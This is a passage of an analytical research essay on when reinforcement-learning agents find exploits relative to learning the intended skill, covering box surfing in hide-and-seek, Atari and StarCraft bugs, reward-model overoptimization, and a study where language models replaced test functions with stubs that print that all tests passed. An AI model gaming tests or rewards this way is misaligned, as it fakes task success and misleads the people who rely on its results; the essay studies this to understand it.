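or once in 100 million games. Now suppose seekers have become used to dragging objects and climbing ramps, so that they bring a box to a ramp in half of all games and climb onto it in half. The chance rises to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/100, or once in 40,000 games.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) argues that, in general, the more complex a behaviour is, the less likely it is to arise spontaneously. The skills seekers had learned from using ramps would have made box surfing far more likely to happen by accident.

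But the same calculation casts doubt on this explanation. If seekers surfed by accident once in 40,000 games, they would have done it nearly 7,000 times in the 270 million games between ramp defence and box surfing. Even untrained seekers would have done it about four times in 380 million games. If two of the steps each happen in half of all games, the other two would each have to happen in only about 1 game in 8,200 for the average wait to be 270 million games. That is possible, especially since the calculation ignores the need for the steps to come in the right order. But it is at least as plausible that seekers surfed by accident long before 380 million games and learned almost nothing from it.

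An agent could surf once without learning to do it regularly. Baker and colleagues stored experience in a buffer of 320,000 chunks, each ten time steps long, and discarded each chunk after at most four rounds of updates. A surfing attempt that lasted 100 time steps would fill ten chunks, or about 0.003 percent of the buffer. Chance variation in the other games could easily outweigh its effect, and later updates could undo whatever the policy had learned from it. For surfing to become common, it had to recur often enough, and earn enough extra reward each time, for many small changes to add up.

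### Missing incentive

Seekers also needed a reason to surf, and the hiders gave them one. Leibo and colleagues, who introduced the term autocurriculum, explain the idea with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones makes it a game people have studied for millennia, because each player's progress changes the problem the other has to solve.

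They call such a change a "challenge", and define it as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. While the ramps were still free, a seeker that had learned to climb them could push one against the shelter and drop in. Surfing would have brought it to the same place by a longer route with more chances to fail. It would have earned little or nothing extra, and perhaps less, since seekers lose a point for every time step in which all hiders stay hidden. At about 110 million games, hiders began to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. Seekers could then no longer push a ramp to the shelter, so surfing became more valuable relative to that strategy, even though it worked exactly as it had before.

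Leibo and colleagues call the result "exploration by exploitation". An agent tries new behaviour because the best behaviour it knows no longer works, without setting aside effort for experiments. In hide-and-seek, the training method also encouraged variety by giving the policy a small bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random.

Other versions of the game also suggest that incentives affect when strategies appear. Where hiders ran away behind boxes instead of building shelters, seekers had ramps but no shelter to climb into, and they never learned to use the ramps. In the food-protection game, where hiders learned to trap seekers in a corner, Baker and colleagues varied a penalty for hiders who got too close to the walls. The trap appeared after about 35 billion samples with no penalty, 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied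 throughout. Taking a seeker to a corner brings hiders close to the walls, so the penalty made this strategy less rewarding. When the penalty applied throughout, hiders also learned to push seekers with a long box while staying near the centre, so some of the extra delay may have come from learning a harder technique.

However, after hiders began building closed shelters at about 25 million games, there was only a short period when seekers had little reason to surf. For the first 75 million of those games, seekers had no reliable way in, so surfing would have been very valuable to them. They then learned to use ramps, which takes fewer steps than surfing, and this removed most of the extra value of surfing. Hiders restored that value only 10 million games later by locking the ramps.

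Biologists have studied a similar delay in much more detail. In a long-running experiment, twelve populations of *E. coli* lived on glucose in a liquid that also contained plenty of citrate, which they could not use. One population evolved the ability to use citrate after about 31,500 generations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted a copy of the genetic change responsible into bacteria preserved from earlier in the experiment. The change seemed to raise even the original ancestor's fitness by about 1 percent, though this was near the limit of what they could measure. In the strain where the change had evolved, the benefit was a little over 2 percent.

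The change was therefore probably beneficial from the beginning. Leon and colleagues conclude that it could not spread early because mutations that improved growth on glucose brought larger gains and outcompeted it. Ramp use may have displaced surfing in a similar way between 25 and 110 million games, though competition among bacteria is only loosely comparable to an algorithm adjusting a single policy.

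The incentive to surf may also have grown gradually after the hiders learned to lock ramps. Ramp defence appeared at 110 million games, but some teams may still have left a ramp free long afterwards, which would have let seekers use ramps as before. This could account for part of the remaining delay, but Baker and colleagues do not report how much extra reward surfing would have earned at each point in training.

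### Slow search

Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after ramp defence, although seekers could already climb ramps and had a reason to surf. The next longest wait between stages, for ramp use, was 75 million games. The incentive alone cannot explain the delay unless it grew extremely slowly.

One likely cause is that the reward gave seekers little guidance. A seeker outside a closed shelter scores the same whether it drags a box to a ramp or stands still. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses the family of algorithms that includes the one used here. They estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise its average reward. In one example, the agent must move along a chain of positions to reach a reward at the end. The chance of getting there by random exploration falls exponentially with the length of the chain, and a policy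 that never reaches a reward has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad the policy is.

A near-zero gradient can therefore mean either that a policy is nearly optimal or that it never reaches the situations where it could do better. This may be why ramp defence looked like the end of the experiment. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also proves that the gradient shrinks towards zero as rewards become sparser, and proposes extra rewards for exploration as a remedy. Hide-and-seek may be a less extreme case, because a seeker that climbs onto a box can see over walls. If seekers sometimes spotted a hider this way, they would have earned some reward for climbing before they learned to ride the box.

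A simple model shows how skill, incentive and search combine. Suppose a seeker chooses once per game between surfing, with probability *p*, and its usual play, and that surfing earns *G* more reward on average. The simplest policy-gradient rule, with a learning rate η, increases a small *p* by about

ηGp²

per game. One factor of *p* is there because the algorithm learns about surfing only from games in which the seeker surfs. The other is there because the same adjustment to the network changes a very small probability less than a moderate one. If surfing starts with probability *p*₀, it becomes common after roughly

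1/(ηGp₀)

games. Skills raise *p*₀, the incentive raises *G*, and η stands for how quickly the algorithm learns from what it finds. Making surfing ten times more likely at the start shortens the wait tenfold, and so does making it ten times more rewarding. If surfing earns nothing extra, it never spreads, however skilled the seekers are.

In this model, the probability has only doubled halfway through the wait. After nine-tenths of the wait it has risen tenfold, for example from once in 40,000 games to once in 4,000. Surfing would then seem to appear suddenly after a long period without change. Baker and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how far each update can shift the policy and rescales the learning signal, so the model cannot predict when surfing would actually appear.

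Their algorithm also had to assign credit for a success among a seeker's many actions. It used a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward would follow from each situation. When the outcome was better than predicted, the algorithm credited the preceding actions, but the credit shrank by about 5 percent for each time step between the action and the surprise. With the settings Baker and colleagues used, an action 50 time steps earlier got only about 7 percent of the full credit. A seeker that dragged a box to a ramp long before it saw a hider therefore learned little directly from the success. It learned more once the value function predicted more reward for a seeker on top of a box.

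### What the ablations show

Baker and colleagues changed or removed parts of the training set-up one at a time, a method known as ablation, to see how each affected training. The standard set-up used a network of 1.6 million parameters and a batch of 64,000 chunks for each update, and its agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes. The table shows the effects of several changes, including some to the variety of the games.

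| Change to the standard set-up | How far agents got |
|---|---|
| Batch of 32,000 chunks | Ramp defence, after a similar number of games |
| Batch of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks | Not as far as ramp defence |
| Value function sees only what the agent sees | Ramp use |
| No walls | Ramp defence |
| No walls, one agent per team | Two stages |
| No walls, one agent per team, fixed boxes and starting places | Two stages |

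The batch size results fit the idea that useful experience was rare. Cutting the batch from 64,000 to 16,000 roughly doubles the noise in each update, because the update averages over fewer samples. The extra noise makes it harder to pick out the effect of a few successful games. Baker and colleagues write that the runs with small batches "never converged". In its announcement, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that these runs did not reach ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have reached it with more training.

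During training, the value function received information about the whole arena, including hiders behind walls, whereas each agent's policy had only that agent's own observations. When Baker and colleagues removed this extra information, training never got past ramp use with the same amount of computing. A likely reason is that a value function given the hiders' positions can reflect a seeker's progress towards them before the seeker sees anyone. Without those positions, much of the outcome appears random. If the extra information mattered for learning to lock ramps, it probably mattered even more for a longer sequence such as surfing.

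Variety in the games also seems to have helped agents find new strategies. Baker and colleagues call tool use a difficult exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. With random starting positions, some of those steps are sometimes already done. Random walls may also help, since hiders who can use a wall as one side of a shelter need fewer boxes and leave more for seekers to ride.

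Most of these results are about progress to ramp defence, so they are only indirect evidence about surfing. Whatever slows the first four stages also delays surfing, the fifth, but it need not lengthen the gap of 270 million games between the fourth and fifth. The variant without walls but with one to three agents per team is more informative. Its hiders learned to lock the ramps, so seekers had both the climbing skill and a reason to surf, but this was not enough to produce surfing within that run. Longer training might have produced it, or removing the walls may have made surfing less useful.

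Baker and colleagues also found that changing the minimum number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own locks instead of having teammates share them, could drastically increase the number of games needed. The figure of 380 million is therefore specific to one environment and training method, and does not measure how difficult surfing is in itself.

Pretrained agents show how much the method of search can matter. In *AgentGarten*, a seeker whose leap from a ramp fell short moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. An agent that can work out why an attempt failed doesn't have to find a better one by chance. But these agents also began with more knowledge, so we can't tell from their speed how much of the original delay came from slow search.

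### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by locking the ramps from the first game. They would use hiders from just after 110 million games and stop them from learning. These hiders build shelters and lock both ramps but leave spare boxes unlocked. One group of seekers would start untrained, and the other would start with the policy that seekers had at about 100 million games, when they could already climb ramps. Both groups would have the same incentive throughout because the hiders would not change.

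If the skilled seekers learned to surf within a few tens of millions of games, the original delay probably came mostly from an incentive that built up slowly. If they still needed hundreds of millions, slow search would be the better explanation. The untrained seekers could not practise by putting a ramp against a shelter, because the ramps would already be locked at the edge. The longer they took to learn surfing than the skilled group, the more the skills learned from ordinary ramp use had helped.

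Skilled seekers might even be slower, because earlier learning can discourage an agent from trying something that has since become worthwhile. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team game. Early in training, its agents could not defeat a powerful creature called Roshan, so they learned to avoid him, and they kept avoiding him after they became strong enough to win. The developers solved this by setting Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that he was sometimes easy to kill. Seekers that have failed to move locked ramps for millions of games might similarly learn to ignore them. The skilled group should therefore start from a policy saved before seekers encountered locked ramps, and a third group could start from a later policy to measure the effect of that experience.

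The bacterial experiment suggests another test, which would require no further training. Leon and colleagues inserted the citrate change into preserved strains to measure how it affected fitness at different times. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 strains they tested from between the ancestor and the first citrate user, and by more than 20 percent in five of those 11. Researchers could similarly take copies of the seekers from throughout training, use a fixed program to make them surf in a few thousand games, and compare their reward with what they earn in normal play. This would measure *G* directly and show whether the incentive jumped at 110 million games or grew slowly afterwards.

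Researchers could also start some games with a seeker already standing on a box beside a locked ramp. If surfing then appeared quickly, the delay came mainly from the difficulty of reaching that position. If it still took very long, the seekers more likely had trouble learning to grip and steer the box, or connecting those actions with the reward that followed.

Repeating the original training many times would help distinguish a lucky discovery from a gradual build-up. If surfing depended on a single rare accident, the time at which it appeared would vary greatly between runs. With an average wait of 270 million games, the earliest and latest of three runs would typically be about 400 million games apart. If surfing instead grew out of many small improvements, it should appear at much more similar times in each run. Baker and colleagues give a single date for their three runs, which is not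 enough to tell which of these happened.

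## Which other games and simulations produced exploits after competence?

Box surfing might be peculiar to one environment. Several other games have produced exploits that look like the work of skilled agents, and they can be checked against the same three conditions. First, there must be evidence that the exploit became established after the intended skill. Second, the exploit must have required that skill, since otherwise the order could be a coincidence. Third, the agents must have learned a substantial part of the intended solution instead of just the exploit. Box surfing meets these conditions fairly well, because seekers could already find hiders and climb into shelters, and they could not have surfed without climbing.

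| Case | Did it come after the intended skill? | Did it need that skill? | Did the agent also learn the intended solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert: huge score after the first level | Very probably | Yes | The first level only |
| Q*bert: luring an enemy over the edge | Unknown | No | No |
| Montezuma's Revenge: reappearing key | Unknown | In a full game, but not during training | Yes |
| StarCraft II: farming shields | Unknown | Probably some fighting skill | Unknown |
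| StarCraft II: leaving the area of control | Unknown | No | No |
| Food protection: trapping the seekers | No, the intended skill never appeared | No | No |
| Minecraft: items without crafting | No, it came first | No | No |
| NetHack: hallucinating the goal | Unknown | No, only some combat | No |

Only the first Q*bert exploit comes close to meeting all three conditions.

### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of platforms, avoiding enemies, and completes a level by changing the colour of every platform. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy. In each round, their algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network and let each copy play one game. It then adjusted the network's weights towards those of the 50 highest-scoring copies.

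One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game should then have advanced to the next round. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the agent quickly gained close to 1 million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why this happens, but it is clearly an exploit.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say when in training the agent found the bug, but their scores show roughly when. They trained three runs and tested each in 30 games at two points, labelled "1 hour" and "5 hours". At "1 hour", the runs averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points, and each run got the same score in all 30 games. At "5 hours", one run averaged 263,242. The paper reports that the network that exploited the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games. Scores of just under 1 million points in the other eight would produce almost exactly that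 average, so this must be the same network. It therefore learned to use the bug between the two tests.

They do not report when that run first completed a level. But the agent reached the bug by completing the first level, so it must have learned to do that earlier or at the same time. Exploiting the bug then seems to have taken much less skill, because the agent only had to keep jumping once it had reached the right situation. Box surfing, by contrast, required seekers to combine several abilities in a new order.

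The learning algorithm may also have helped. A single game of surfing would have taught a hide-and-seek agent very little, but in the evolution strategy one lucky game was enough to put a network at the top of the ranking. With the weights Chrabaszcz and colleagues used, the top network contributed about 8 percent of the next update, compared with 2 percent if all 50 networks had counted equally. Even so, only one of the three runs found the bug.

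The evolution strategy found a second exploit in Q*bert. After collecting some points, the agent stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the trick. This exploit took some timing, but unlike the first, it didn't require the agent to complete the level.

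### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is another Atari game, where the player explores chambers and collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps. An agent acting at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got around this by recording one of their own games, which scored 71,500 points. They first trained the agent from positions near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on, they moved the starting point back a little. The agent eventually played the whole game without help and scored 74,500.

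The agent mostly followed the recorded route but picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappeared after a while, which let it depart from the recording. It is unclear whether this was an exploit. Salimans and Chen's paper calls the reappearing key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", but the description of the accompanying code, *atari reset*, says that the agent exploits "a flaw in the emulator", the program that imitates the old Atari console. Using the key was an exploit if the emulator brought it back by mistake, but simply good play if the game's programmers meant it to return. Neither source gives evidence to settle the question.

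The agent learned the intended solution, since it could play from the beginning and beat the recorded score. But its skill was narrow. When Salimans and Chen forced it to repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000.

The order is harder to establish because training ran backwards through the game, so an exploit that appears late in the game may have appeared early in training. The key reappears 4 minutes and 25 seconds into a double-speed video, which is nearly 9 minutes into a game of about 12. The agent first practised this part when it had learned little more than the last quarter of the game. It could have discovered the exploit then, long before it learned to get through the earlier chambers, or later, since it continued to play through this part from earlier starting points.

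Whether an exploit has prerequisite skills depends partly on where training episodes start. In a full game, an agent has to survive for almost 9 minutes before it can use the key. During training, the researchers started the agent nearby, so it could find the key without any of the skills needed to get there.

Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (OpenAI, 2018) describes the behaviour of only one trained agent. It also reports large random differences between runs, some of which failed to converge, so we can't tell whether other agents would have used the key.

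### The StarCraft agents

Dharna and colleagues present two exploits in the StarCraft II battles as a sequence, but the firsthand accounts in the same collection do not support this. In their version, agents first learned to farm the enemy's shields for reward and then, "once the shield-regeneration exploit was patched", broke the simulator by leaving the area of control. If accurate, this would be a good example of agents moving on to more sophisticated exploits as they improved.

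Researchers rewarded StarCraft agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. Protoss units regrow their shields, and Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recalls that agents passed up chances to kill these units and let their shields recover so that they could damage them again. For example, immediately killing an enemy with 100 hit points and 50 shield points is worth 150 points of damage, but the agents can earn another 50 each time its shield fully recovers.

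Farming shields probably took some fighting skill, because the agents had to damage enemies without killing them and survive while the shields recovered. But Samvelyan doesn't say when the behaviour appeared or whether the agents had already learned to win battles, so they might have learned to do damage without learning to win.

His colleague Jakob Foerster places the other exploit, leaving the area, in "the first experiments" with agents trained "without reward shaping", which means without extra rewards for intermediate progress such as damaging an enemy. Agents could farm shields only because they received such rewards, so the agents that left the area trained on a different reward and may well have come first. Even if the researchers had already fixed the shield exploit by then, that order would reflect the history of their software, not the order in which a single agent learned the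 exploits.

These agents only handed the fighting over to the game's built-in AI, so it is also an exaggeration to say that they broke the simulator. The rising rewards were not evidence of competence, although Foerster and his colleagues took them to mean that the agents were learning to fight until they looked at what the agents were doing.

### The food-protection game

The food-protection variant of hide-and-seek is easier to date than the StarCraft exploits, but it fails the test for another reason. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pellets of food over a large square in the middle of an empty, walled arena. Two seekers tried to collect the food while three hiders tried to stop them, with seven long boxes available. Each pellet a seeker collected gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 points from every hider.

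A game lasted 200 time steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, and only the seekers could move during the last 60. The hiders therefore needed a defence that would hold while they could not move. Baker and colleagues hoped they would build a large fort around the food.

After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. The trapped seekers could not reach any food, so the hiders protected all of it without putting boxes around it.

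The exploit appeared late in training, but not after the hiders had mastered the intended skill. They had learned to move boxes and coordinate with each other, and the trap was itself a small fort, but they never learned to build the large one. The hiders used teamwork, but Baker and colleagues did not test a lone hider, so we don't know whether they needed to.

In a variant of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues rewarded three hiders for eating food that reappeared at random places within a central square. The hiders had eight long boxes and faced two seekers. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion samples. When they were one-fifth as long, this took 45 billion. At one-quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves. The larger fort may have been too difficult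 to build.

In the food-protection game, the corresponding fraction was two-thirds. If this also refers to the length of a side, a fort around all the food would have needed a perimeter more than two and a half times as long as the one hiders had failed to build at one-quarter. Hiders also had one fewer box in this game. A partial fort would have been easier but would have left some of the food exposed. Trapping the seekers took a lot of training but was probably still much easier than the solution Baker and colleagues had in mind.

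It is debatable whether trapping the seekers was an exploit, whereas box surfing relied on a much clearer flaw. The designers wanted the hiders to protect the food, and the reward measured exactly that. Pushing a motionless body into a corner is also physically realistic. The strategy completely surprised Baker and colleagues, but they called it efficient and did not list it among the exploited inaccuracies. The strongest reason to call it an exploit is that the designers froze the seekers to give the hiders time to build, and probably did not consider that the hiders could move them.

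### Two candidates from Minecraft and NetHack

Dharna and colleagues describe two more cases in which an agent's ability affected whether it found an exploit. In one, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, first by imitating people in online videos and then by reinforcement learning. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it as real.

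An agent that had learned from the full range of videos exploited this glitch. It then failed to learn even how to make a pickaxe, because it had no real crafting table. Another agent, trained further to imitate just the first few minutes of human games, where players repeatedly gather wood and make simple tools, avoided this problem. The researchers attribute this to its being better prepared to craft items properly. Only real tools lead to further rewards, so an agent that already knows how to use them has less to gain from the glitch.

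The other case comes from NetHack, where the task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to create an additional reward that encouraged exploration. Their agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of games, but it did so by staying on the first level and killing and eating a monster called a yellow mold. This made the character hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing appearance. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

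Earlier learning methods had not found this loophole. The researchers speculated that their method explored more effectively and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. If so, a more capable method found an exploit that weaker ones had missed, which fits the expectation that some exploits require ability. However, this compares different methods rather than different times in the training of one agent. The agent needed to fight and survive on the first level, but it never had to learn to descend to the Oracle, which was the point of the task.

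### What collections of anecdotes can show

Late exploits may be more common than the few clear cases suggest, because people rarely record the details needed to identify them. A typical anecdote describes what the designers wanted and what the agent did instead, but omits when the agent began doing it, how well it could perform the intended task by then, and how many other runs produced the same behavior. Someone retelling the story years later may also put events in the wrong order, as probably happened with the StarCraft agents.

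The collections are not random samples either. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers and chose 32 "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues selected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented and the rest from interviews, publications and other public accounts. Both groups looked for surprises. Late exploits could be overrepresented because an exploit is surprising when everyone believes training has finished. But a very simple exploit that defeats an elaborate experiment also makes a good story, so we can't work out how common either kind is by counting anecdotes.

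Repairs introduce another bias. Lehman and colleagues describe what usually happens after a surprise of this kind: "Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused". In the first builds of hide-and-seek, for instance, hiders ran away forever behind a wall until the researchers added boundaries. Suppose an environment contains ten exploits and agents find eight on the first day. If the researchers repair those eight and start again, the run they publish will contain only the two late exploits, and readers might conclude that exploits usually follow competence.

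The published record omits early exploits that researchers repair, and it may also omit late ones because researchers stop training before they appear. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues had trained only to the "1 hour" point, their final scores would have shown no sign of the million-point bug. Baker and colleagues would likewise have missed box surfing if they had stopped when they thought the hiders had found the last strategy.

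A fairly simple remedy would be to save copies of the agent throughout training and test each one on both the intended task and the exploit. We can roughly date the Q*bert bug only because Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved an earlier copy of each network, which they did to allow a fair comparison with published results.

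## In controlled experiments, which comes first, the skill or the exploit?

To measure how skilled an agent was when it began to exploit a flaw, researchers can plant the flaw themselves, train the agent on the flawed proxy reward, and keep a true reward aside for testing. If the true reward rises before the exploit takes over, the skill came first. Such experiments have found both orders, and most of the late exploits were simple.

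### Larger networks and longer training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each of which left out or misrepresented something the designers wanted. They trained agents on the proxies and then measured the true reward.

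In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward dropped with five of the nine proxies. With four of these, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size because the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a phase transition.

One such switch occurred where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which kept the average speed higher. For example, suppose ten cars are driving at 20 metres per second. If an eleventh merges and everyone slows to 18, the average is 18. If it stays stopped on the ramp, it never completes its journey, but the average is 200/11, or about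 18.2.

Stopping a car takes almost no driving skill, but only the larger networks learned to do it. A weaker learner can therefore fail to learn an exploit that is easy to perform. Perhaps the small networks could not detect such a slight gain, but Pan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The researchers also tried other ways of making agents more capable. When they gave cars finer control over their acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More frequent COVID testing, which gave the agent a better picture of the outbreak, lowered the true reward slightly.

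These comparisons are all between separate agents, so they show that more capable agents often exploit more, but not whether a single agent learns the skill or the exploit first. The evidence on training time addresses that question more directly, but it comes only from Riverraid. The true reward was for surviving while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. At first the two rewards rose together, but further training on the proxy lowered the true reward. The agent had made real progress before it began to sacrifice smooth flying, though flying jerkily is a fairly simple exploit.

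Another version of Riverraid rewarded agents for staying alive without shooting. Some agents used a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. This is a much clearer exploit, and it required no flying. Pan and colleagues do not say when in training it appeared.

### Real gains, then losses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in language models, the true reward rose and then fell regularly enough to fit a formula. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward, which they call the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences and used these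 as proxies.

To measure how far training had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the initial policy π₀. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers *y* that the trained policy gives. It is zero before training and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that were once unlikely. They defined the distance *d* as its square root. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

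R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. They also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the formula was

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward reaches its peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. For best-of-*n* sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gold reward returns to zero.

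Without a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance *d* grew roughly in proportion to training time. By the formula for reinforcement learning, a policy therefore improves for the first 1/e, or 37 percent, of the time from the start of training to the point where it has lost everything it gained, whatever the formula's constants. The formula is only a fit, and it cannot be right at the very start, where its slope is infinite.

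The peak comes later with a better proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, and lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found when they enlarged their agents' networks, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

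The early gains are real, but the policy also exploits the proxy's mistakes from the start. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus random error, choosing high-scoring answers favours lucky errors as well as good answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The gold reward peaks when the growing damage from the proxy's mistakes begins to outweigh the improvement.

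One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose one about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

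Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how long the gains last. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

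√(min{log M, K}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further brings no more real gain and risks over-optimising. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

These experiments involve no distinct exploit that requires particular skills first. They show that the true reward can improve before it declines, but they don't establish whether the improvement made the decline possible.

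### Language models do not start from nothing

The hide-and-seek agents began with random actions and had to learn even to grab a box. A pretrained language model has learned from large amounts of text and code before reinforcement learning begins, so at the first training step it can already write a function, test it and print a message. It may need no further training to carry out an exploit that requires all these abilities.

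An exploit's late appearance is therefore weaker evidence that it is difficult for a language model than for an agent trained from scratch. Researchers can also check for the ability directly by asking the model to perform the exploit before training. If it succeeds when asked but almost never does it otherwise, training only has to make the exploit more frequent. This can happen within a few hundred steps, each based on perhaps a few hundred rollouts (single attempts at a task).

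### Failed hacks, honest attempts, successful hacks

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked hacking step by step in two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely trained language models on automatically checked tasks, so that any hacking would come from the new training rather than earlier training of the same kind.

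The models solved medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode collection. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Wu and Tang also allowed the models' code to replace the function that ran the tests, though they never suggested it. A model could earn all 3.5 points by solving the problem or by substituting tests that always passed.

Each training step used 16 problems, with 16 rollouts for each. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares rollouts on the same problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Wu and Tang repeated the training with five random seeds for each model and found the same three phases.

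During roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the test function, but the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution failed. In one rollout from step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a function to decide whether two strings are one edit apart. Its test wrongly expected "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which differ by one inserted letter. The rollout earned only the 0.5 points for compiling.

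From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, now with functions that checked nothing and printed that all tests had passed. This hack soon dominated. After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 percent of a separate set of problems and Llama 78.9 percent.

Attempts to hack came before honest solving, but successful hacks came only after a period of honest attempts. Studies that date the onset of hacking therefore need to state whether they mean attempts or successes. *SimHack* (2026), for instance, defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts show hacking.

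The early rollouts also may not have been attempts to cheat. Programmers often write a few tests below a function, and a model trained on their code may do the same out of habit. A test with a wrong expected answer looks more like careless programming than a way around the evaluator. Wu and Tang count these rollouts as failed hacks because the models replaced the tests. But the models may have started with an ordinary coding habit, and training may later have favoured a version of it that cheated.

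The hack that worked only had to print a message. The one that failed was harder because it had to write real checks that pass, which requires a solution and expected answers that agree. Difficulty therefore does not explain why the successful hack came late. More likely, the models rarely wrote empty tests at first because the code they had learned from seldom contains them. The first 25 steps included only 6,400 rollouts, so a rare behaviour had few chances to earn reward.

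Wu and Tang also tested whether the models went back to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they trained the models on easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which still solved fewer problems, returned to hacking.

They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 of the 256 rollouts. Successful hacking appeared sooner in both models as the limit fell. This test is more informative because it reduced the reward for honest work without changing the problems or the starting model. Incentives alone can therefore change when an exploit appears, as they may have done in hide-and-seek.

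Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts also improved the later hack by refining the model's understanding of what a passable output looks like. Their own results give some reason to doubt this conjecture. The limits on correct solutions shortened the period of honest attempts, yet successful hacking came sooner. A better understanding of the problem also does little to help a model write a hack that prints a message. Researchers could test the conjecture by training models to solve problems honestly for different lengths of time before giving them access to the tests.

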